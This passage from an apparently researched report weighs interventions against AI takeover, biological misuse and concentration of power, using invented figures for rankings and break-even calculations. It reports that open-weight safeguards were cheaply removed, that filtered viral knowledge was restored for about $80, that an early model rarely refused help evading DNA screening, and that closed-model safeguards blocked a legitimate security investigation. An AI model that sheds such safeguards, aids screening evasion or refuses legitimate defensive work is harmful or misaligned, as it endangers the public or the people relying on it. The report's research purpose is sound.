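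Each extra project is also another chance to build a misaligned system. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building one that takes over. If their failures are independent, three projects carry a risk of about 14% (1 − 0.95³). But companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one system would often appear in the others. The risk from three projects would therefore be between 5% and 14%.

A merger would very probably concentrate power. The merged project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and legislators could restrict its lobbying. But these arrangements would depend on policy, whereas a company with rivals has to offer good products to survive. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become dominant could itself be dangerous, because powerful people would take bigger gambles to avoid losing. It finds the net effect of concentrated power on the other AI risks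 unclear.

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western AGI project would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but it is more confident that nobody should be sure either way. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a project shared between countries to the alternatives, but lists concentration of power among its main reservations. So whether a project is good or bad overall may depend more on who governs it than on whether it is the only one.

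### Open weights and biological harm

The conflict is sharper for open release. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated a break-in to its systems by OpenAI's agents. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

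Open weights also weaken a few companies' control over AI, but they are a limited defence against a coup. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Power depends on having better AI than other people, so a model from last year may offer little protection against someone with exclusive access to a far stronger system. But biological harm depends on a model's absolute capabilities, so a model that can give real help with a pathogen is just as dangerous after newer models overtake it. Open release probably protects better against slow routes to power, such as one company becoming everyone's only source of AI advice.

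Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say people download more than three million times a month. Developers also cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model. Anthropic was able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, partly because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees.

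The safeguards inside open-weight models are weak. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says it was "pretty trivial and low-cost" for her team to remove the safeguards from several capable open-weight models in a study. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have undone even purpose-built safeguards with modest retraining, at least when developers added them after the main training.

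Filtering the training data looked like a better answer, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for it. The researchers trained small language models on filtered text and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested held when the researchers combined retraining with outside information.

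Filtering has done worse on specialised biological models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. The filtered models were worse at predictions about viruses and nearly as good at everything else. Retraining on the missing data restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, had already found that such models could sometimes recover the excluded knowledge quickly. These results matter for policy because developers have sometimes used filtering to justify open release, as the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological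 models* (2026) notes. The results also weaken the case for funding filtering in specialised models, though the case is stronger for language models.

Developers could at least measure the danger before they publish a model. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* described an attempt to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. Few developers have done the same. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed standards for evaluation, and most met none.

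The minus sign in the table is well supported, but none of this evidence shows how much open release raises the chance of a successful attack. Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

### Sharing with several trusted parties

Giving only one actor access to dangerous capabilities makes a coup more likely, but giving everyone access makes misuse more likely. Forethought therefore proposes sharing them with several trusted parties, such as auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of different branches of government. Even a ban on using a capability can create a monopoly if one person finds a way around it.

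This works only if a few outside parties provide most of the protection against a coup. Suppose that each has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping an attempted seizure of power, and a 1% chance of letting the capability leak to a terrorist. If the parties act independently, the results are:

| Outside parties with access | Chance that none stops the attempt | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
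| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 18% |

The first five parties cut the chance of a successful seizure by 97 percentage points and add 5 points to the chance of a leak. The next 15 cut the chance of a seizure by only 3 more points and add another 13 to the chance of a leak. In practice, sharing would help less than this, because trusted parties are not independent. A head of state can put pressure on several agencies at once, and legislators from the ruling party may all ignore an attempted seizure.

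How many parties should have access also depends on the capability. Forethought would give hacking capabilities first to people securing critical systems and then to a wider group. It would share AI research capabilities with a developer's employees and auditors, so that nobody could create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. It would usually make strategic advice public, since someone with exclusive access might outmanoeuvre everyone else. Biological design should be among the more restricted capabilities, because it helps a terrorist much more than it helps a citizen resisting a coup.

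OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already restrict access to certain advanced capabilities by vetting the users who want them, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). RAND supports this approach for biology, citing the example of human genome data, which researchers can use under controls that protect privacy. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of what AI agents can do in biology, recommends blocking all users from getting help with evading DNA screening, but giving tiered access to some other laboratory skills.

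These programmes do much less to prevent concentration of power. The company chooses whom to admit and can later shut them out, and a vetted vaccine researcher can't see what its executives are doing. To limit executives, outsiders need access that the company can't withdraw. For strategic capabilities that stay private, Forethought wants trusted parties to have the same access as the project's executives and the head of state.

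Some critics argue that most work against concentration of power does more harm than good, because it spreads technologies with dangerous uses that nobody can adequately defend against. They also ask why anyone should fund such work when companies, universities and governments are already spreading the technology with budgets far larger than spending on AI safety.

The objection is strong against openly releasing models with serious biological skills, and it has some force against subsidising computing power for everyone. It doesn't apply to most work on concentration of power. Contract terms, clauses in model specifications, disclosure laws and research on detecting secret loyalties all limit what powerful people can do, and none of them gives anyone else a dangerous capability. Auditors with deep access are a partial exception, because each one adds another way for a model to leak.

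Society's ability to defend itself can also change. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* lists more resilient societies as one of three conditions for open release, along with stronger safeguards and clear thresholds. A country with good wastewater monitoring and stockpiles of masks could tolerate more capable open-weight models than a country with neither. In the meantime, developers can release a model in stages, giving a small group access first, watching for unexpected uses, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring.

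### When a spillover cancels the benefit

Break-even calculations show how large a spillover has to be before it reverses a recommendation. Suppose keeping several AI projects separate, instead of merging them, lowers the risk of a human takeover by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of an AI takeover because the projects race more. If a human takeover is one tenth as bad as an AI takeover, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points in the risk of an AI takeover would cancel the benefit.

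That threshold depends entirely on how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, people alive at the time lost 10% in a seizure of power and 50% in an AI takeover. The seizure was a fifth as bad, so the threshold moves to 0.2 points. Future generations lost 60% and 80%, so for them the threshold would be 0.75 points. Nobody can forecast a merger's effect on the risk of AI takeover to within a tenth of a point, so someone who thinks a human seizure of power is much less bad than an AI takeover should be wary of any measure against such a seizure that might speed up a race.

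The second calculation applies to open release. Suppose that publishing a model lowers the risk of concentration of power by 0.05 points and raises biological risk by 0.02 points. With C as the badness of a seizure of power and B as the badness of a biological attack, the net payoff is:

> 0.05 × C − 0.02 × B

This is zero when B is 2.5 times C, so the release is harmful if a biological attack counts as more than 2.5 times as bad as a seizure of power. With the earlier hypothetical losses, the release does more good than harm by a wide margin, because the attack is half as bad as a seizure of power for people alive at the time and a sixtieth as bad for future generations. But those losses assumed a pandemic that killed about one person in twenty. If open weights mainly added to the risk of a virus that could kill half of humanity, the attack would be five times as bad as a seizure of power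 for people alive at the time, and the release would do more harm than good by that measure.

The threshold also depends on the two probabilities. If the 0.05-point benefit depends on the release weakening a monopoly, and there is only a 50% chance that it will do so at all, the expected benefit is 0.025 points. The biological risk rises either way, so the threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If the benefit is certain but biological risk rises by 0.05 points instead of 0.02, the threshold is 1.

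If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, the harm and the benefit of the developer's own release both shrink by about the same proportion. If both fall by 90%, the threshold is still 2.5.

### Interventions that serve all three risks

Spillovers can also make an intervention more valuable than its effect on a single risk suggests. 80,000 Hours points out that alignment audits help against both AI takeover and concentration of power, because they make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with an AI system's objectives. An auditor can look for a hidden aim without first knowing whether someone put it there or it arose by accident.

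Outside testers have also found weaknesses in biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model three weeks before its release. With the external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup layer of protection. A short outside review can therefore change a model before release, at least when the developer cooperates.

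The invented figures below show how such an intervention can rank first overall. In this example, every intervention costs the same and the three catastrophes are equally bad. Each figure is an expected fall in risk, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Misalignment | Biological attack | Concentration of power | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits with disclosure | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.14** |
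| Stronger security at developers | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.12** |
| Tests for deception | **0.10** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Detecting secret loyalties | 0.01 | 0 | **0.09** | 0.10 |
| DNA screening | 0 | **0.08** | 0 | 0.08 |

Audits and security take the top two places in the overall ranking, but neither ranks first against any single risk. Three specialists who each considered only one of the risks would therefore all put a different intervention first.

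Audits do not have a large advantage over tests for deception, which move ahead if an AI takeover counts as more than 1.75 times as bad as each of the other catastrophes. Disclosure could also have harms that the table omits, because news of a breakthrough might prompt rivals to race. Forethought accepts that some information is too dangerous to publish, and would give the full version to trusted parties and a redacted one to the public.

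In its note on a single Western project, Forethought observes that protecting weights from theft effectively extends the leader's advantage over China. It also extends a leading company's advantage over its rivals. A longer lead gives the company time for safety work, which lowers the risk of AI takeover, but it also leaves fewer people able to resist if the company's leaders try to seize power.

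Suppose the 0.04 in the table combines a fall of 0.06 from stopping insiders and a rise of 0.02 from protecting the leader's advantage. Security that stops thieves but not insiders would lose the 0.06 fall. Its total would be 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.06, and it would drop from second place to last. It would become harmful overall if protecting the lead raised the risk of concentration by more than 0.08 points.

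Security measures therefore need to restrict the people who pay for them. Forethought proposes that developers let staff use models without safeguards only through systems that record the staff's activity, or with permission from several people. Better still, developers could avoid creating such models. A funder should favour security projects that include these controls, and should ask whether outside auditors will keep their access once the new protections are in place.

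## Building the ranking and testing it

Ranking interventions across all three risks requires estimating each part of the leverage formula for every option, multiplying the parts, and checking how easily the order changes. Few people have tried this publicly, and the closest attempts leave out part of the calculation.

### Published rankings

The most systematic attempt, *Expert Survey* (2025), covers only technical research. In a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts about 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure. Experts chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5.

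The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average scores gave a "promise" score out of 25. The researchers dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76, including these:

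| Area | Raters | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting abilities that emerge as models grow | 3–4 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 3 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evaluating deception and scheming | 4 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Detecting abilities that ordinary tests miss | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 6 |
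| Access control | 4 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |

Access control means restricting who and what can reach a model's weights. Experts rated it slightly more important than evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, but it ranked 42 places lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much.

The scores are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The evaluations ranked second had only three raters, and would have come 14th if one rater had scored tractability two points lower. The area in sixth place had 16 raters who largely agreed, so its score is probably more reliable than most of those above it.

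Multiplying the scores is also questionable, because they measure agreement rather than amounts. An expert who strongly agrees that an area is important may be very sure of a modest benefit. The result also depends on how the answers are numbered. If they were numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, with every expert's opinion unchanged, access control would fall from 44th to 48th, and the evaluations would score 1.9 times as much as access control instead of 1.5 times.

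The tractability scores apply only to a budget of $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for important areas where that sum would achieve little, most of them in security engineering. A government with $500 million to spend might reasonably rank access control above the evaluations.

The survey's omissions are a bigger problem for someone comparing all three risks. It deliberately excluded laws and other governance options. It included "Methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", but too few experts rated it. The importance question assumed that somebody would implement the solutions, and neither question asked whether the work would happen anyway. The survey closed in March 2025, long before Chen and colleagues' AI agents learned to fix measurable alignment failures cheaply.

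Coarser scales can leave several options tied. Hendrycks, in a post on research problems in machine-learning safety, rated each problem with up to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Making AI systems honest, making them averse to seeking power, and teaching them to make moral decisions all got three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Such ratings can help someone find a field to explore, but they're too coarse for choosing between two grants.

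In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked items separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, with contributions from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. A free collection of security tools and guidance was the most cost-effective, and none of the top three items for cost-effectiveness was among the ten most important. A cheap project can easily rank first on cost-effectiveness without being able to absorb much money.

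Three of the authors also have a commercial interest in the results. They work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and specifications for such testing ranked second on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for its influence.

### Two rankings by judgement

Dickens chose his recommendations by ruling out whole fields. He set aside technical research because it already gets much more money than policy work. He then set aside policy research because advocacy gets even less, citing an estimate of three governance researchers for every advocate. Two of his four top ideas are talking to policymakers about the risk of extinction from AI and drafting laws for them to sponsor. The other two concern animal welfare, which is outside the three threat models.

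Dickens also gave up on misuse, AI-enabled coups and several other problems. He argues that there is little benefit in starting now if advanced AI can help solve them, and almost no hope of solving them in time if it can't. He admits that this decision deserved more attention than he gave it. The argument is least convincing for interventions that can reduce a risk without solving the whole problem. A government could buy masks within a few years, and a company could add limits on the use of its AI to its next contract.

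Eliminating fields first saves a lot of time, but it can rule out an excellent project in a crowded field. Dickens thinks one or two of the ideas lower on his list probably belong at the top, though he doesn't know which.

Todd instead avoids options that divide the people he respects, such as an indefinite pause, a single national project or the open release of every model. His 11 priorities cover all three risks, and the last is to improve the list. Avoiding divisive options makes him less likely to recommend something harmful, but it can also exclude an option that is excellent on one view and bad on another, even when the first view is much more likely to be right.

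Todd and Dickens disagree mainly about what people can achieve before advanced AI arrives. Todd includes pandemic defences and work on the balance of power, both of which Dickens's argument about timing would rule out. Neither estimates how much risk his recommendations would remove. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can't settle the disagreement because it didn't examine which mitigations would work, though it proposes another Delphi study that would.

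### Six options at the same cost

The next table shows a complete ranking with invented figures. It includes two options for each risk, and each option costs a funder $10 million. For the stockpile, this pays for design work and persuading a government to buy the equipment, since $10 million would not buy enough of it. "Adopted" means adopted and still in place when needed, which combines two of the four links between effort and result. The three catastrophes count as equally bad for now, and there are no spillovers.

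| Option | Size of risk | Removable share | Works | Adopted | Additional | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment stockpile | Biological, 2% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 70% | **0.0756** |
| Loyalty audits | Power, 5% | 10% | 30% | 40% | 80% | **0.048** |
| Contract rules | Power, 5% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 60% | **0.0375** |
| Slowdown preparation | Misalignment, 10% | 30% | 50% | 4% | 50% | **0.030** |
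| Model safeguards | Biological, 2% | 20% | 60% | 90% | 10% | **0.0216** |
| Alignment research | Misalignment, 10% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 25% | **0.020** |

For the stockpile, the calculation is 2% × 20% × 90% × 30% × 70%, or 0.0756 percentage points. That is roughly a 1 in 1,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

The stockpile is the best option and alignment research the worst, even though misalignment is the largest risk and five times the size of biological attack, the smallest. The stockpile removes an average of 3.8% of the risk it targets, compared with 0.2% for alignment research, and this 19-fold difference outweighs the difference in the size of the risks.

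Model safeguards, the other biological option, come fifth, so the table doesn't show that biological attack is the best field to work in. Companies would probably build them anyway. If they had the same 80% additionality as the loyalty audits, they would gain 0.173 points and come first by a wide margin.

### How bad each catastrophe is

The order so far depends on treating an AI takeover as no worse than a biological attack. If a takeover is ten times as bad, slowdown preparation is worth 0.30 and alignment research 0.20, and both overtake the stockpile. Slowdown preparation takes first place once a takeover is more than 2.5 times as bad, and alignment research passes the stockpile at 3.8 times.

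A tenfold difference is not extreme given the hypothetical losses used earlier to compare the risks. Under those losses, an AI takeover is ten times as bad as a biological attack for people alive at the time, and a seizure of power is twice as bad. For future generations, a takeover is 80 times as bad as a biological attack, and a seizure of power is 60 times as bad. The table applies these ratios to the same six gains, counting a biological attack as 1.

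| Option | All equally bad | For people alive at the time | For future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment stockpile | **0.076** | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Loyalty audits | 0.048 | 0.096 | **2.88** |
| Contract rules | 0.038 | 0.075 | 2.25 |
| Slowdown preparation | 0.030 | **0.30** | 2.40 |
| Model safeguards | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Alignment research | 0.020 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Each column has a different winner, although every estimate of what the options would achieve is the same.

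Todd's preference for options that look good from many points of view would favour slowdown preparation. It comes first in only one column but is worth at least 40% as much as the winner in all three. In their worst columns, loyalty audits are worth 32% as much as the winner and the stockpile 3%. Someone undecided between these views might reasonably choose slowdown preparation, even though it came fourth in the original ranking.

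### Changing one estimate at a time

The simplest test of the original ranking is how far each estimate can move before a different intervention ranks first. The stockpile's gain is 1.6 times that of the loyalty audits, so it loses first place if its chance of adoption is below 19% rather than the estimated 30%, if the risk of a biological attack is below 1.3% rather than the estimated 2%, or if the project costs more than $15.8 million.

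The adoption estimate looks like the weakest of these, because the American government was slow to act even on DNA screening, which is much cheaper. If the stockpile had only a 10% chance of adoption, it would drop to fourth place.

The estimated 30% chance that loyalty audits work may also be too high. If it were 22%, the success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the audits' gain would fall to 0.035 points and they would rank below contract rules.

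### Replacing points with ranges

All the estimates could be wrong at once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an option's true gain is within a factor of four of the figure in the table. This is roughly the result if each of the four estimates after the size of the risk could be wrong by a factor of two, because independent errors partly cancel. The 90% range would then be 0.019 to 0.30 points for the stockpile and 0.005 to 0.08 points for alignment research.

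Those ranges overlap a lot, but the ranking is still informative. If errors are independent between options and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, the stockpile has an 87% chance of being better than alignment research and a 65% chance of being better than loyalty audits. It is the most likely of the six to be the best, but its chance is only about 45%, so one of the others is probably better.

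Ranges also help catch a common mistake in point estimates, entering a middling guess where the formula needs an average. A ranker who thinks the chance of a slowdown being adopted could be anywhere from 1% to 16% might enter 4%, because it is four times the bottom of the range and a quarter of the top. But if 1% and 16% are equally likely, the average is 8.5%. With that average, slowdown preparation gains 0.064 points instead of 0.030 and moves up to second place.

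Multiplying averages can also mislead when two of the estimates tend to be high together. Governments are more likely to agree to a slowdown if a serious incident shows that alignment is hard, which is also when a slowdown would remove the most risk. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In the first, a slowdown would remove 50% of the risk and has a 7% chance of adoption. In the second, it would remove 10% and has a 1% chance. The averages are still 30% and 4%, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 1.2%. But the average of the two products is 1.8%, so the true gain would be 0.045 points, 1.5 times the figure in the table.

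### Why the winner is probably overestimated

An option can rank first because it is good or because somebody overestimated it. The top-ranked option therefore tends to be overestimated, even if the ranker isn't biased towards any option. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

Large errors make this effect large. If all six options were equally good and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of four of the truth, the highest estimate would typically be almost three times the true value and 1.7 times the second highest. In the original ranking, the stockpile leads loyalty audits by a factor of only 1.6, so errors of this size could easily produce that lead by chance.

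A ranker can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the average for similar projects, and moving unreliable estimates further:

> corrected gain = average gain + w × (estimated gain − average gain)
>
> w = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

"Spread" is how much true gains typically differ between projects, and "error" is how far the estimate typically is from the truth. Both are standard deviations in percentage points. If the estimate is perfect, w is 1 and the estimate stays the same. If the error is much larger than the spread, w is close to 0 and the estimate has almost no effect on the result.

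Say that projects at this price gain 0.02 points on average, with a spread of 0.02. The errors below are also invented.

| Option | Estimated gain | Typical error | w | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment stockpile | 0.0756 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| Loyalty audits | 0.048 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.029 |
| Contract rules | 0.0375 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.034 |

The stockpile stays first, but its gain falls by more than a third. Contract rules overtake loyalty audits because their estimate is more reliable. This may be because several companies have already signed similar terms. If the errors were the same for every option, the gains would move closer together but their order would not change.

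The average for similar projects is hard to know in a field this young, and a ranker who sets it too low will dismiss good ideas. An easier precaution is to ask someone who hasn't seen the ranking to re-estimate the top few options. Their errors may also be large, but those errors didn't affect which options ranked highest.

### Adding one spillover

Loyalty audits might also find accidental misalignment. If they removed 3% of the misalignment risk, with the same chances of working, adoption and additionality as before, that would add 10% × 3% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 0.029 points. The audits' total would rise to 0.077, just ahead of the stockpile. So a spillover that removes only a few per cent of a large risk can change which option ranks first.

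But companies already have reasons to look for accidental misalignment, so this part of the benefit probably has lower additionality. If additionality were 25%, as it is for alignment research, the audits would have to remove about 9% of the misalignment risk to rank as high as the stockpile.

The same test can also lower an option's rank. Slowdown preparation has a 2% chance (4% × 50%) of causing a slowdown that would not otherwise have happened. If such a slowdown gave one government more control over AI and raised the risk of concentration of power by 1 percentage point, the expected increase in that risk would be 0.02 points. The 50% chance that the slowdown works doesn't reduce this figure, because a government could gain that control even if the delay did nothing for alignment. Slowdown preparation's net gain would be 0.010 points, and it would drop to last place.

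### When to split a budget

A funder with $10 million who accepts the original estimates should spend it all on the stockpile. If half the money would achieve half as much, dividing it between the stockpile and loyalty audits would gain 0.062 points instead of 0.076. Uncertainty about which project will succeed is not enough reason to divide it, because lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 2.0% to 1.9% prevents as much expected harm as lowering it from 1.9% to 1.8%. Investors, by contrast, spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them more than doubling it would help.

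Diminishing returns are a better reason. In the next table, each further $10 million spent on an option gains half as much as the previous $10 million. The bold figures show the best way to spend $60 million.

| Option | First $10 million | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment stockpile | **0.0756** | **0.0378** | 0.0189 |
| Loyalty audits | **0.048** | **0.024** | 0.012 |
| Contract rules | **0.0375** | 0.0188 | 0.0094 |
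| Slowdown preparation | **0.030** | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| Model safeguards | 0.0216 | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| Alignment research | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The best allocation gains 0.253 points in total. Giving $10 million to each option would gain 0.233, or 92% of that, while spending all $60 million on the stockpile would gain only 0.149. So with a large budget and steeply diminishing returns, a funder who distrusts the ranking can spread the money evenly with little loss, which is much better than putting it all into the apparent winner.

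Splitting money between projects is a bad idea when a project is worth little until it is complete. Half the money needed to design a respirator may produce no respirator, and half a package of pandemic defences may not stop an outbreak.

Disagreement about values can also justify a split. If half of a foundation's trustees care mainly about people alive today and half mainly about future generations, each group could direct half of the money. In the example, the first group would choose slowdown preparation and the second loyalty audits. Alternatively, they could fund only slowdown preparation, which might be an acceptable compromise because both groups rate it highly. To the second group, it is worth 83% as much as loyalty audits, while to the first group, loyalty audits are worth only 32% as much as slowdown preparation.

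### Which estimate to improve

The value of a better estimate is the chance that it changes the funder's decision, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. The table shows this calculation for a funder with $10 million who would otherwise choose the stockpile. Each uncertain estimate has two equally likely values, and the original ranking used their average.

| Estimate | Possible values | Change of decision | Value of knowing |
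|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the stockpile | 10% or 50% | At 10%, switch to loyalty audits | 0.0114 |
| Whether loyalty audits work | 10% or 50% | At 50%, switch to loyalty audits | 0.0022 |
| Additionality of the stockpile | 50% or 90% | None | 0 |
| Whether alignment research works | 10% or 30% | None | 0 |

If the stockpile's chance of adoption is 10%, it gains only 0.0252 points, and loyalty audits would gain 0.0228 more. There is a 50% chance that the stockpile's chance of adoption is that low, so finding out in advance is worth 0.0114 points. The stockpile gains 0.0756 points for $10 million, so at that rate the funder should be willing to pay up to about $1.5 million to find out.

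A study would rarely give a certain answer, and its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If it were right 80% of the time, a discouraging result would lower the estimated chance of adoption to 18%. The stockpile would then gain 0.045 points, slightly less than loyalty audits, and the study would be worth only about $175,000.

Long shots can deserve more investigation than their ranking suggests. Knowing whether the chance of a slowdown is 1% or 7% would not change the decision. But the 4% estimate could also be the average of a 90% chance that the true figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 31%, perhaps because governments are already discussing an agreement in private. At 31%, preparing for a slowdown would gain 0.23 points, three times as much as the stockpile. Finding out which figure is true is worth 0.0157 points, more than any of the estimates in the table.

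How bad the catastrophes are relative to each other may deserve even more attention. A funder might think there is a 50% chance that an AI takeover would be as bad as a biological attack and a 50% chance that it would be ten times as bad. On average, it would be 5.5 times as bad, so the funder should choose slowdown preparation. Learning that the two were equally bad would justify switching to the stockpile, for a gain of 0.0456 points. Since there is a 50% chance of that answer, settling the question is worth 0.0228 points, twice as much as knowing whether a government would adopt the stockpile. No study can settle it completely, because part of the question is how much future generations matter, but a funder can work out an answer before paying for any research.
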